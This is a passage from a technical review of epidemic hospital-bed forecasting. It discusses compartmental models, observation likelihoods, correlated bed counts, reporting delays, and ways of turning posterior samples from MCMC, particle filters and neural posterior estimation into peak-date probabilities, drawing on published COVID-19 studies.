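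The long-stay group makes the bed peak later. With the fitted values for the less severe patients, the lag formula puts the peak in occupied beds about 20 days after the peak in admissions in a very broad wave. With a single-humped distribution that has the same mean and scale parameter, the lag is about 11 days. France's first wave was too narrow to show the full difference, but a forecaster using the single-humped distribution would still have expected the bed peak too early.

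Even the occupancy model, which fit six data series closely, implied an unrealistic death rate of 71% among intensive-care patients, about three times the reported share. Foutel-Rodier and colleagues conclude that many other patients must have died on wards later in their stay, a pathway their model still lacked.

The Mexican model also assumes that every patient who dies has passed through U1 and U2. If some patients die on ordinary wards, fitting the model to death counts will tend to inflate U1. With i at 50%, the model counts two patients in U1, for an average of 10 days each, for every death. The problem may be milder than in France because U1 also includes patients on respiratory support outside intensive care.

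### Admission probabilities and delays in Aragón

Some of these quantities can be estimated without a transmission model. Aleta, Blas-Laína and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the COVID-19 hospitalization dynamics in Spain using Bayesian inference*, started from daily detected cases in the region of Aragón between July and December 2020. They modelled admissions on day t as

A(t) = Σ C(i) × pH × φ(t − i), over all earlier days i

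where C(i) is the number of cases on day i, pH the probability that a detected case leads to admission, and φ the distribution of the delay. They estimated pH at 9.0%, with a 95% interval from 8.6% to 9.4%. The median delay from detection to admission was 3.5 days, and the median stay was 12 days.

Aleta and colleagues first used admissions to estimate pH and the delay, then used occupied beds to estimate the length of stay. They could not have separated these quantities using occupancy alone, because many short stays can fill as many beds as a few long ones.

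The median delay in patient records was 4 days, close to the estimate, but the median stay was only 8 to 9 days for survivors and 9 for those who died. Aleta and colleagues consider the figures compatible, but a difference of three or four days in the typical stay is large when the aim is to predict when bed use will peak. They also modelled the delay with a half-Cauchy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite. Taken literally, it implies that 7.5% of admitted patients entered hospital more than 30 days after detection, which makes the tail much less believable than the median.

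The 9% applies to detected cases, so it cannot replace EpiBeds' 3.6% of all infections. The two figures would be consistent if testing found 40% of infections. A change in testing changes pH. After Asturias began using antigen tests in November 2020, the model overestimated admissions there, probably because the region was finding more mild cases.

### What these models leave out

Like the formula for B(t), the Mexican model has no limit on beds, because Capistran and colleagues assume that hospitals can add as many as they need. In practice, a full hospital may shorten stays by discharging patients early, or turn others away. Capistran and colleagues report that occupancy in the Mexican states reached at most about 80% in intensive care and 95% for hospital beds overall, although some hospitals filled up.

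The main versions of the Mexican model and EpiBeds also leave out age. Capistrán and colleagues tried a version with four age groups, whose chances of needing a bed and of needing intensive care varied by nearly a factor of 100. They kept the simpler model because they judged its forecasts good enough and the age-structured one could take much longer to fit. Overton and colleagues did not have patients' ages for all of their data. An average fraction across all ages works only while the mix of ages among infected people stays the same. In Aragón in early summer 2021, infections rose mainly among people aged 15 to 25, and fewer people were admitted than the model predicted from these cases.

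The length of hospital stays can also change within a wave. From April 2021, Aragón had more occupied beds than the model predicted, even though admissions still matched the predictions. Aleta and colleagues infer that patients were staying longer, but without discharge data by age they could not tell whether vaccination of the oldest people or new variants had caused this.

Some patients also take routes that the models lack. Leclerc, Fuller and colleagues (2021), in *Importance of patient bed pathways and length of stay differences*, found five routes through English hospitals. About 82% of patients stayed on a general ward throughout, but in the national data 7.5% went straight into critical care, which includes high-dependency and intensive care beds. Neither EpiBeds nor the Mexican model has this direct route. EpiBeds also leaves out patients who return to intensive care after leaving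 it, because there were few of them and the data on them were sparse.

Leclerc and colleagues tested how much patients' routes through hospital matter by predicting occupied beds from recorded admissions, once with a separate length of stay for each route and once with a single average for each type of bed. At University College Hospital in London, ward occupancy peaked at 59 patients on 31 March 2020. The model with separate routes came closer to the size of the peak, predicting 54 patients, but placed it three days late, on 3 April. The model with averages predicted 46 patients on the correct date.

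For England as a whole, critical-care occupancy peaked at 2,881 on 12 April. The model with separate routes predicted 4,530 on 14 April, and the one with averages predicted 3,835 on 11 April. The separate routes made the estimate of the peak's size worse because the lengths of stay in the national data were already too long for most regions. Patients who needed only a ward bed stayed for an average of 4.4 days at University College Hospital and 9.6 days in the national data. A hospital forecasting its own peak will probably gain more from measuring its own patients' stays than from adding compartments.

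Some hospitals specialise in critically ill patients and receive them from others nearby. A model that predicts such a hospital's admissions only from local infections will miss these transfers.

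## How hospital counts are compared with the model

A trajectory from the compartmental model gives an expected number of admissions, occupied beds and deaths for each day. The observation model gives the probability of the recorded counts if that trajectory is correct. This probability is the likelihood in Bayes' rule, so the observation model determines how much the data can narrow the range of possible peak dates.

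### The Mexican likelihood and overdispersion

Capistran and colleagues fit the Mexican model to two daily series, confirmed cases and deaths. The expected count for each day is μ = px, where x is the number of admissions or deaths in a model trajectory that day and p is the probability that each one is recorded. They set p to 0.85 for cases and 0.95 for deaths, because they thought a sick person was more likely to stay away from hospital than a hospital was to miss a death. If a trajectory has 100 admissions in a day, the expected count is 85 confirmed cases. The other 15 people still occupy beds in the model, so it overstates demand if they stayed at home.

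The recorded count follows a negative binomial distribution with mean μ and

variance = θ1μ + θ2μ²

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, which corresponds to θ1 = 1 and θ2 = 0. Epidemic counts are usually overdispersed, meaning that their variance exceeds their mean, because infections occur in clusters and reports arrive in batches. The likelihood of a whole trajectory is the product of the probabilities of each day's counts in both series, which assumes that the errors are independent.

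In the June 2020 version of the model, Capistrán and colleagues fixed θ1 at 2, and θ2 at 1 for cases and 0.5 for deaths. For an expected 100 cases, these values give a standard deviation of about 101, compared with 10 for a Poisson distribution, so 20 cases or 200 cases in a day would both be unremarkable.

The amount of overdispersion makes a large difference to what a forecaster can learn from the data. Suppose 30 daily counts average 100 and double every two weeks. With Poisson noise, the 95% interval for the doubling time is about 13 to 15 days. With the Mexican values for cases, it is about 1 to 12 weeks. If the model allows too little overdispersion, a few odd days can pull the fit towards them, and the range of peak dates comes out too narrow.

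Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, criticise a model from Imperial College London for assuming too much overdispersion. For every hospital series, the model used a variance of μ + μ²/2, where μ is the expected count. For an expected 200 deaths, this gives a standard deviation of about 140, compared with 14 under a Poisson distribution. The recorded hospital deaths showed no sign of varying more than a Poisson distribution allows. Assuming such a large variance gives the data little weight relative to the priors. The Mexican values for deaths imply almost the same standard deviation.

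In EpiBeds, the English model, Overton and colleagues instead estimate the overdispersion of each series from the data. They set the variance to a constant multiple of the mean, so the noise shrinks relative to the counts as they grow. In the first wave, the estimated overdispersion was small for admissions and total beds but large for intensive-care beds and deaths.

That need not contradict what Wood and Wit found for deaths, because an overdispersion parameter absorbs the model's errors as well as the noise in the counts. EpiBeds kept the probabilities of death constant throughout the wave, although patients became younger and treatment changed. High overdispersion in a fitted model can therefore be a sign that the model is wrong.

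### What each series shows about transmission

Hospital series lag behind infections by different amounts. The delays below apply to a broad wave and follow from EpiBeds' first-wave values, which include 4.85 days from infection to symptoms and another 5.2 days from symptoms to admission.

| Series | Average delay from infection | Noise | What can change it besides transmission |
|---|---|---|---|
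| Admissions | 10 days | Small daily counts, weekly cycle | Testing in hospital, admission criteria |
| Hospital deaths | 20 days | Small daily counts | Patients' ages, treatment, definition of a COVID-19 death |
| Ward occupancy | 21 days | Smooth, but errors persist for days | Admission criteria, lengths of stay, discharge policy |
| Intensive-care occupancy | 28 days | Smaller numbers, errors persist for longer | Patients' ages, treatment, who gets intensive care |

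Admissions are the best guide to current transmission, but they provide little information about the last ten days. The two occupancy delays are averages over all patients in hospital beds, so a sudden fall in transmission will slow the rise in occupied beds sooner than readers might expect from the table, though occupancy may keep growing for some time.

Admissions can also fall even if transmission does not. In Portugal, almost every confirmed case went to hospital in the first days of the epidemic, but only a small share did by late July 2020. Mendes and Coelho (2021), in *Addressing hospitalisations with non-error-free data*, suggest that doctors learned which patients needed admission and that hospitals became more selective as cases increased. If a model assumes that a constant share of cases is admitted, part of this change will look like a fall in infections.

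English admissions included people who first tested positive after entering hospital, some of whom had caught the virus there. They were counted on the date of their first positive swab. Wood and Wit cite reports that hospital-acquired infections at times made up a quarter of hospitalised cases. EpiBeds treats patients infected in hospital as arrivals from the community, so an outbreak within hospitals can look like faster transmission outside them.

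Intensive-care occupancy depends more on who is ill. In September 2020 it rose faster in England than the EpiBeds model could reproduce, because the people entering hospital were relatively young and doctors are more likely to send severely ill younger patients to intensive care. Anyone judging the epidemic's growth by intensive-care occupancy alone would have overestimated it.

Deaths occur too late to show a recent change in transmission, but they provide a check on the scale of the epidemic. Capistran and colleagues fitted their model to cases and deaths because cases measure the flow into hospital and deaths measure part of the flow out. They did not fit it to occupied beds, so they could use that series to check the model's predictions.

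### Successive bed counts share the same patients

The number of occupied beds changes only through arrivals and departures. *Data-Driven Modeling of IRCU Patient Flow in the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2025) gives the daily balance as

X(t+1) = X(t) + A(t+1) − L(t+1)

where X is occupancy, A is admissions and L is discharges. Most of tomorrow's patients are already in their beds today. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system*, which describes Austria's forecasts, gives average stays in early 2021 of 10.7 days on ordinary wards and 13.4 in intensive care. If ward stays were exponentially distributed, 91% of the patients would still be there the next day and 52% a week later.

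Suppose that, by chance, 20 more patients than expected arrive on Monday. Occupancy will be about 18 above the model's trajectory on Tuesday, 17 on Wednesday and 10 the following Monday. If the likelihood assumes that daily errors are independent, this one chance event is counted repeatedly as evidence that the trajectory is too low.

The noise in a single day's occupancy may be modest. According to *A stochastic programming approach for dynamic allocation of bed capacity*, occupancy has a Poisson distribution if patients arrive at random and there are enough beds. If the expected occupancy is 400 patients, the standard deviation would then be 20. However, the errors on different days are correlated. When occupancy is steady, the correlation between two days equals the expected share of the earlier day's patients who are still in hospital on the later day.

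Lambert, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Autocorrelated measurement processes and inference for ordinary differential equation models*, calculated the effect of ignoring such correlation. They assume that each error is ρ times the previous one plus fresh noise. For a series with a constant average, treating the errors as independent understates the variance of the estimated average by a factor of

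(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)

With ρ at 0.91, as in the Austrian example, the factor is about 21, so intervals from a long series are between four and five times too narrow. Thirty days of bed counts give about as much information on the average as two independent counts. These numbers are only a guide because an epidemic curve is not constant, but in simulations by Lambert and colleagues the formula was also a reasonable approximation for some models with changing curves.

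For Singapore's 2003 SARS outbreak, *Using autoregressive integrated moving average (ARIMA) models* reports a coefficient of 1.02 between the number of isolation beds occupied on one day and the number occupied the day before. Part of this reflects the rise and fall of the outbreak itself, so the coefficient overstates the correlation between errors around a well-fitting curve.

Wood and Wit avoid most of the problem by fitting changes in occupancy. They model arrivals and departures as independent, and use weekly changes because both follow a weekly cycle. Changes alone don't determine how many beds are in use, so they add the sum of all the daily bed counts as one more data point. Their main conclusions about when Rt fell below 1 were the same with the original likelihood, so the correction does not always change an estimate much. It matters more when the forecast includes the width of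 the interval, as a peak-date forecast does.

Overton and colleagues multiply separate likelihoods for admissions, total beds, intensive-care beds and deaths, and treat the days within each series as independent. Patients in intensive care also count towards total beds, so they contribute to two of the four likelihoods. In two-week forecasts made during 2020, 77% of the counts fell inside the 90% intervals. Overton and colleagues attribute many of the misses to changes in transmission, but treating correlated errors as independent would also make the intervals too narrow.

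Cumulative counts are an extreme case of the same problem. If patients never left hospital, occupancy would equal cumulative admissions, and every error would remain in all later counts. In *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015) simulated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels. They fitted an SEIR model (SEIRD without the deaths) to the weekly counts and separately to the cumulative counts. The R0 estimates were fairly accurate on average with both, but with cumulative counts the 99% confidence intervals contained the true R0 only about 25% of the time.

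King and colleagues give three reasons for this overconfidence. The fit treats correlated errors as independent, and it underestimates the noise because a running total looks smooth. The model is also deterministic, so one set of parameter values always produces the same curve. It leaves out chance in who infects whom, so the uncertainty grows too slowly as the forecast extends further ahead.

*Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic* compares published estimates from 11 models fitted to cumulative counts with those from five models fitted to counts for separate periods, usually weeks. The median uncertainty interval for R0 was about 85% narrower in the models fitted to cumulative counts. The models also differed in other ways, so cumulative counts may not explain the whole difference.

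King and colleagues recommend fitting stochastic models, which include chance in transmission, to the raw counts and comparing simulated outbreaks with the real one. When they did this for Guinea and Liberia, their fitted model produced more week-to-week variation than the data contained, a sign that it described those outbreaks poorly.

The Mexican model and EpiBeds are both deterministic. Wood and Wit justify using such models for English regions because the numbers of infected and susceptible people there are large, except at the very start of the epidemic. This argument is weaker for a small city or a single hospital, where a few chance infections can change how many beds are in use.

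### Incomplete recent days and false peaks

Modellers use the term right truncation for the shortfall caused by reports that have yet to arrive. The table below shows its effect on two invented series, one with a steady 100 admissions a day and one growing by 5% a day.

| Days before the forecast | Share reported so far | Steady: actual | Steady: recorded | Rising: actual | Rising: recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
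| 6 | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 97% | 100 | 97 | 105 | 102 |
| 4 | 92% | 100 | 92 | 110 | 101 |
| 3 | 84% | 100 | 84 | 116 | 97 |
| 2 | 70% | 100 | 70 | 122 | 85 |
| 1 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 128 | 64 |
| Same day | 20% | 100 | 20 | 134 | 27 |

The steady series appears to fall sharply, and the rising one appears to have peaked five days ago, although admissions have grown every day since. A model fitted to these counts without correcting for late reports will treat the drop as a fall in transmission or a shortage of susceptible people, and will forecast a peak that is too early and too low. Counts of occupied beds are less affected, since a hospital can count its patients each day, but regional totals will still be too low if some hospitals report late.

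Capistran and colleagues deal with truncation by dropping the last 11 days of data. Mexico's records gave the date each patient's symptoms began, so the team adds four days to approximate the date of arrival at hospital. A forecast made on 20 June would therefore use patients who fell ill up to 9 June, and treat the last of them as arriving on 13 June. If incubation takes five days, those last patients were infected around 4 June.

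The June 2020 version used the date of the first hospital visit and dropped the last seven days. Both versions allow about a week for a visit to reach the database. Where reports took longer, the newest counts were still too low, and peak dates published for Mexican cities may have been too early. Adding four days to every symptom onset date also ignores the variation in how long people wait before going to hospital. It shifts the curve without spreading it out, so the resulting admissions curve is somewhat too sharp.

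The alternative is to keep the recent counts and model the delay. If F(d) is the share of reports that arrive within d days, the expected count for day t, in data available on day T, is

μ(t) = p × x(t) × F(T − t)

For yesterday's row in the table, the model would compare the 50 recorded admissions with an expected 50 instead of 100. Forecasters can estimate F by comparing earlier versions of the data with later ones.

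Adjusting for reporting delays uses more of the data than discarding recent days, but the newest counts remain weak evidence. If the share of admissions reported on the same day varies between 15% and 25%, a count of 20 could correspond to 80 to 133 admissions, even before random variation. Delays may also lengthen when hospitals are busiest, in which case a model that keeps using the earlier reporting shares would underestimate admissions close to the peak. Discarding recent days is safer if reporting is erratic, but it delays detection of real changes.

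### Reconstructed data in Portugal

Mendes and Coelho used data from Portugal, which published daily confirmed cases, deaths, recoveries and occupied beds, but not daily admissions or discharges. Until 24 May 2020, the recovery figures also left out recoveries recorded by primary care. The health authority then added 9,844 earlier recoveries at once.

To reconstruct the missing series, Mendes and Coelho first worked backwards from the dates of confirmed cases to estimate when people had become infected and infectious. They modelled the time from symptoms to confirmation with a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers, whose mean fell from 5.3 days in early March to 4.7 days in April.

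They then searched for recovery rates that reproduced the occupied beds and the corrected total of recoveries. This spread the 24 May batch over the preceding weeks. The resulting discharges gave them the missing admissions:

admissions = change in occupied beds + discharges + deaths

If occupancy rises from 500 to 510 while 20 patients go home and five die, the hospital must have admitted 35 patients. If discharges were wrongly estimated at 40, the same calculation would give 55 admissions. Any error in the reconstructed discharges therefore causes an equal error in admissions. Mendes and Coelho set admissions to zero when the formula gave a negative number.

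Mendes and Coelho fitted their Bayesian model to the reconstructed series with Poisson likelihoods, as if the series had been observed directly. The posterior therefore leaves out the uncertainty of the reconstruction. The model estimated an average recovery time outside hospital of 63.6 days (95% interval 62.9 to 64.4), more than four times the roughly 14 days clinicians expected. Mendes and Coelho attribute the discrepancy to delays in reporting recoveries, and the authority later released another batch of 13,529 recoveries. The reconstruction made the data consistent enough to fit, but the interval was too narrow to reflect the error in the estimated recovery time.

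### Hospital-only data in Sussex

*Predicting and forecasting the impact of local outbreaks of COVID-19* (Campillo-Funollet, Van Yperen and colleagues, 2021) models the epidemic in Sussex, in south-east England, without community testing data. It uses daily admissions, discharges and occupied beds from 24 March to 15 June 2020, and weekly deaths inside and outside hospital. The paper rewrites its SEIRD model in terms of these observed quantities, then estimates the parameters by maximum likelihood, which looks for the values that make the data most probable and uses no priors.

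Hospitals revised earlier admissions and bed counts as more patients were tested, so changes in occupancy did not always match the recorded arrivals and departures. Campillo-Funollet and colleagues used the records without reconstructing a consistent series, and attributed every difference between model and data to a single error term that covered recording mistakes, chance and faults in the model. They estimated that survivors stayed 18.3 days on average, compared with about 12 in EpiBeds' first-wave values. The gap could reflect local practice or the inconsistent records.

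In one study, researchers refitted the model to runs of 12 to 51 consecutive days of data and predicted the next 10, 20 and 30 days. About 15 days of data were enough to predict admissions and discharges accurately, but occupied beds needed about 30. The researchers suggest that this is because admissions are a daily rate and occupancy is a total. Another possible reason is that successive bed counts are correlated, so each new count adds little information. All the data came from a period when the model could describe transmission with a single Rt of 0.69, so the test does not show how many days of data a forecaster would need before a peak.

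## From posterior samples to a probability for each peak date

Fitting a model to hospital counts gives the forecaster a sample from the posterior, often several thousand sets of parameter values. To forecast the peak date, the forecaster runs the model forward with each set and counts how many runs peak on each date. Sampling takes nearly all the computing time and the counting is quick, but many forecasters skip the counting and publish a summary that readers can't use to work out the peak date.

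### Counting the dates

For each of K draws from the posterior, the forecaster takes four steps:

1. Take the parameter values and the number of people that the same draw puts in each compartment on the forecast date.
2. Solve the equations forward to the end of the time window to get a trajectory.
3. If the target is the recorded series, draw a count for each future day from the observation model, and use the recorded counts for past days. If the target is the underlying curve, keep the trajectory as it is.
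4. Apply the smoothing and the rule for ties, then note the date T and the height M of the maximum.

The probability of a peak on date d is then approximately

P(T = d) ≈ (number of draws with T = d) / K

The compartment values and parameters in step 1 have to come from the same posterior draw. A few infections growing fast and many infections growing slowly can both fit the recent counts, but mixing those draws could pair few infections with slow growth, which may not fit.

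Leaving out step 3 makes the forecast for a recorded series too confident, because noise alone can move the highest daily count most of a week from the peak of the underlying curve. For occupied beds, though, the noise should not be independent from day to day, because a chance excess of patients lasts for days. Independent noise produces a jagged series whose maximum is too high and whose peak date varies too much. Simulating patients' arrivals and departures avoids this.

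The number of draws also limits the precision of these probabilities. With K independent trajectories, an estimated probability p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/K). For a probability of 20% and 1,000 trajectories, that is 1.3 percentage points. Successive MCMC draws are correlated, so 1,000 of them may give only as much precision as 100 independent ones, which raises the standard error to 4 percentage points. A limited number of draws affects probabilities for whole weeks less than probabilities for single days.

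### What to report

The invented forecast below counts 1,000 trajectories of occupied beds over a 28-day window.

| When occupancy peaks | Trajectories | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the forecast date | 80 | 8% |
| Days 1–7 | 210 | 21% |
| Days 8–14 | 290 | 29% |
| Days 15–21 | 170 | 17% |
| Days 22–27 | 90 | 9% |
| Still rising on day 28 | 160 | 16% |

The 8% in the first row is the chance that the peak has already passed, or the share of trajectories that never rise above their earlier maximum. The peak is most likely to fall in the second week, which also contains the median date. There is no mean date because 160 trajectories have not peaked by day 28.

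The forecaster could run those 160 until each one peaks, but that means assuming that transmission stays the same for longer. Capistran and colleagues consider constant conditions unreasonable for most societies beyond about eight weeks, so it is usually better to report the 16% as "after the window".

The same trajectories can be used to estimate the chance of running out of beds. If 300 of 1,000 trajectories exceed the hospital's capacity on at least one day, the chance is 30%. The trajectories should represent demand for beds, without a cap at the hospital's capacity. Keeping each trajectory's peak date and peak height together also lets planners check whether a later peak would be higher.

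The US CDC already asks for forecasts in roughly this form. In the *FluSight forecast hub* instructions for the 2025–26 season, it asks teams for the probability that influenza admissions will peak in each week and, separately, for quantiles of the peak's height. Teams may also submit sample trajectories. These forecasts also need a rule for ties. When weeks tied for the peak in an influenza challenge based on outpatient visits, CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* added up the probabilities of the tied weeks and the weeks next to them.

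### Why daily quantiles lose the peak

Most published forecasts show a median line with shaded bands around it. To draw them, the forecaster computes the median and other quantiles of all the trajectories' values for each day. A peak date read off the median line can be badly wrong.

For example, three equally likely curves might peak at 100 beds on days 10, 20 and 30, and be so narrow that they don't overlap. On any day at least two of them are at zero, so the median is always zero. A forecast based on the median would appear to show no wave, although every curve contains one. Counting each curve's peak date correctly gives each of the three days a one-in-three chance of being the peak, with a height of 100 beds in every case.

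Wider curves can be more misleading, because the median line then peaks on days when no trajectory does. If the three curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of five days, the median peaks at 61 beds on days 15 and 25. On day 20, when one of the trajectories peaks, the median is only 14 beds.

Daily figures also understate the risk of running out of beds. If the hospital has 80 beds, the chance of needing more is at most one in three on any single day. But all three trajectories exceed 80 at some point, so the forecast probability of running out is 100%.

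Publishing more quantiles for each day doesn't solve the problem, because they don't show which values belong to the same trajectory. Suppose occupancy is equally likely to be 100 or 50 on Monday, and equally likely to be 90 or 40 on Tuesday. The daily quantiles are the same however these values are paired, but the peak date probabilities depend on the pairing. If occupancy goes either from 100 to 90 or from 50 to 40, the peak is certainly on Monday. If it goes either from 100 to 40 or from 50 to 90, the peak is equally likely to be on Monday or Tuesday.

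Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, show that this way of summarising trajectories systematically underestimates their extremes. Suppose the trajectories are bell-shaped curves with a height of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 days, and differ only in their peak dates, which are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 15 days. The median line then never rises above 80, and the 75th percentile never rises above about 95, even though every trajectory peaks at 100.

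Alternatively, a forecaster can rank whole trajectories by how central they are and shade the area that the most central ones cover. The forecaster can also count trajectories to answer a planner's question, such as how likely a hospital is to have at least y admissions a day for x days. If the trajectories have unequal weights, the forecaster adds up the weights instead of counting.

In Mexico, Capistran and colleagues plotted each day's median with bands from the 25th to the 75th and the 10th to the 90th percentile. They write that the trajectory has a 50% probability of lying within the inner band. That is true for any one day, but the probability that a trajectory stays inside the band for the whole wave is usually much lower. Daily bands are useful for estimating how many beds a hospital will need on a given day. A histogram of peak dates from the same trajectories shows more clearly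 when the peak is likely to occur, and it needs no further fitting.

### MCMC and its convergence

All of this assumes that the draws represent the posterior properly. MCMC is the standard way to get them, and it suits deterministic models like the Mexican one, where solving the equations once gives the likelihood of a set of parameter values. Capistran and colleagues used a sampler called the t-walk, which tunes itself and so could run almost unattended for dozens of cities. Estimating how many times transmission had changed would have required a sampler that can move between models with different numbers of parameters. The t-walk had no such version, so they chose the dates of the changes beforehand.

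MCMC draws are reliable only after the chains have converged. The usual check is R-hat, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. It is close to 1 when the chains agree, and many analysts want it below 1.01. If the chains have settled in different regions, the probability of each peak date depends partly on where they started. A forecaster can test for this by comparing the peak dates from each chain.

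### Particle filters and the Scottish model

In a stochastic model, one set of parameter values can produce many different epidemics. The likelihood is an average over all of them and usually has no formula. A particle filter estimates it by simulating many epidemics in parallel and discarding those that diverge from the data.

Wells, Robertson and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling a novel Coronavirus (COVID-19)*, used a particle filter to forecast hospital demand in Scotland. Their SEIR-HCD model adds three compartments to SEIR, for people in hospital, in critical care and dead. Each day's movements follow binomial distributions. For instance, the number of new infections is a draw from

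Binomial(S, 1 − e^(−βI/N))

and the number of people who recover without going to hospital is a draw from Binomial(I, 1 − e^(−1/τ)), where τ is the average infectious period. Each hospital patient likewise has a fixed daily chance of moving to critical care. With 400 patients and a chance of 5%, an average of 20 would move each day, with a standard deviation of about 4.

A particle is one set of parameter values and the number of people in each compartment. Wells and colleagues drew 25,000 particles from the prior and moved each one forward by a day. They weighted each particle by how well it matched that day's reported cases, hospital and critical-care occupancy, and deaths, using negative binomial distributions. Resampling by weight typically removed 50–75% of the particles, so they drew a new set of 25,000 from a log-normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the survivors.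 They repeated this for every day from 8 March to 30 November 2020. From each day, they also ran the particles forward for two weeks without new data to produce forecast trajectories.

The main advantage is that a new day of data requires only one more step, whereas MCMC usually starts again from the beginning. The parameters can also change over time. The estimated transmission rate fell from about 2 per day in March to 0.1 and later rose to nearly 0.5, without anyone specifying when it changed.

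The method has two drawbacks for peak dates. First, it draws new particles from a log-normal distribution, which has a single hump. If the surviving particles form two groups, one leading to an early peak and the other to a late one, the new particles will fill the gap between them and may give a high probability to a date that neither group supported. Second, the particles describe only the present. That is enough to date a peak in recorded counts, because the earlier counts are known, but to date a peak in the underlying curve, the filter would have to store each particle's past.

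In the first wave, the two-week forecasts of hospital occupancy and deaths matched the data well. Critical-care forecasts adjusted more slowly around the peak, although the data stayed inside or just outside the 50% interval. The forecast of 1 September was much worse. It predicted that cases would keep falling, but the second wave was about to begin.

Wells and colleagues attribute the missed wave to infections brought in by summer travellers. They had set imported infections to zero because the model could not distinguish them from local transmission. Counting the peak dates across trajectories would not have revealed the wave, because the trajectories did not contain it. By 15 September the forecasts again showed the right trend.

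A further problem for the hospital forecasts was that, until 15 September, the official occupancy figures included people who had tested positive in the past but were in hospital for something else. From late May, the model's estimates were consistently lower than these figures, and in early September they were close to the level recorded after the definition changed. Because the model was fitted to several data series, it could partly correct for the misleading one, which a model fitted to occupancy alone could not have done.

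Particle filters can also work inside MCMC. The filter estimates the likelihood of each proposed set of parameter values, and MCMC uses that estimate to accept or reject the proposal. Even if the estimate is noisy, the draws come from the correct posterior in the long run as long as the estimate is right on average. However, the method needs many simulations. In *Assessment of Simulation-based Inference Methods for Stochastic Compartmental Models in Epidemiological Research*, Wieland, Waßmuth and colleagues (2025) used 200 particles per estimate and four chains of 50,000 steps, or about 40 million simulated epidemics for one data set.

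### Methods that need only simulations

Approximate Bayesian computation (ABC) does not compute the likelihood. The forecaster draws parameter values from the prior, simulates an epidemic with them, and keeps the values if the simulated data resemble the real data closely enough. To judge this, the forecaster usually compares summary statistics, such as current occupancy and its growth over the past two weeks.

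ABC is easy to program, but Wieland and colleagues point out that hand-picked summaries may be uninformative and that the method needs a huge number of simulations. If one simulation in a thousand is close enough to the data, a sample of 1,000 takes about a million runs. A looser criterion needs fewer runs, but it accepts trajectories that don't match the recent data, which makes the range of predicted peak dates too wide.

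Neural posterior estimation uses every simulation. The forecaster again draws parameter values from the prior and simulates data from them, then trains a neural network on the pairs to output a probability distribution for the parameters given the data. The network is often a normalizing flow, a chain of reversible transformations that turns a simple bell-shaped distribution into a more complicated one. Training adjusts the network so that it assigns high probability to the parameter values that produced each simulated curve. The forecaster then feeds in the real curve and draws parameter values from the resulting distribution.

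A trained network can analyse further data sets almost instantly if they have the same format and come from the same model and prior. It becomes unreliable when the real data look unlike anything in the training set, which might well happen in a new epidemic.

Wieland and colleagues trained their networks on 100,000 simulations each and compared them with the particle filter inside MCMC. For simple models, both methods gave reliable results when checked against a third method. For a larger model with two virus variants, both fitted the data well but gave differently shaped posteriors. Several combinations of parameters produced almost the same epidemic, and the two methods explored these combinations differently. The posteriors agreed better after the researchers fixed the incubation period at five days and merged some other parameters.

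### A test on German intensive-care data

*Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (Bazarova, Jadebeck and colleagues, 2026) compares neural posterior estimation with MCMC, using the number of COVID-19 patients in German intensive care between 24 April and 10 December 2020. The model is deterministic and has eight compartments: susceptible, exposed, infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, severely ill, critically ill, recovered and dead. Only the critically ill compartment corresponds to the data, so much of the information about the others has to come from the priors.

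The exposed period had a uniform prior from 2.67 to 4 days. The average times spent infectious without symptoms, infectious with symptoms, severely ill and critically ill each had a log-normal prior with a median of 10 days and a 95% interval from 6.8 to 14.8 days. The relative infectiousness of people with symptoms could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.9. Transmission could change about every two weeks through a reduction factor, which had a uniform prior from 0 (no reduction) to 1 (no transmission). The model therefore had 8 parameters for a 31-day period and 21 for a 201-day period.

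For the long period, Bazarova and colleagues restricted the reduction factors further, narrowing four of the 15 ranges because their first limits produced many implausible epidemics. In the final version, the first 12 factors had to lie between 0.9 and 1, and only the last three, from about late September, could go down to 0.7. These limits are reasonable for reconstructing the past, but a forecaster in July would not have known when to allow for higher transmission.

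| Period | MCMC time | Neural time | MCMC error | Neural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 days from 24 April | 1,080 s | 71 s | 32 beds | 66 beds |
| 31 days from 1 October | 1,090 s | 61 s | 14 beds | 86 beds |
| 31 days from 10 November | 1,070 s | 60 s | 18 beds | 99 beds |
| 201 days from 24 April | 19,100 s | 157 s | 23 beds | 326 beds |

The errors are root mean squared differences between the recorded occupancy and the average trajectory. The figures for the neural method are averages over 16 separately trained networks. The neural method was about 15 to 18 times faster than MCMC on the short periods and about 120 times faster on the long one. Part of this speedup comes from hardware, since the networks trained on a GPU and MCMC ran on a 32-core CPU. The times also exclude the trials needed to find good training settings.

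An 18-minute MCMC run is fast enough for one hospital that updates its forecast daily. The difference in speed matters more to an agency forecasting for a hundred hospitals, which would need 30 hours on one such machine with MCMC and less than two hours with the neural method.

Bazarova and colleagues say the posteriors for the short periods agree strongly, and the most probable values mostly coincided. But the neural posteriors were generally broader, especially in autumn. One of their measures, the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for identical distributions. It was 9.6 for the spring period, 76 and 46 for the two autumn periods, and 72 for the long one. Two bell curves with the same centre, one three times as wide as the other, have a divergence of about 1.8, so the autumn values are large even if they are totals over all the parameters.

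A second measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It was 0.75, 2.37 and 1.89 for the short periods and 0.35 for the long one. Most of the parameters for the long period were reduction factors confined to a range of 0.1, so they could differ only slightly, whereas most of those for the short periods were durations in days. The lower distance therefore does not show that agreement was best over 201 days.

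MCMC did not converge on the long period, even after 16 million draws. R-hat was above 1.01 for all 21 parameters and reached 1.61 for one, so there was no reliable MCMC posterior to compare with the neural posterior. The chains agreed much better on the predicted occupancy, for which R-hat ranged from 1.01 to 1.25.

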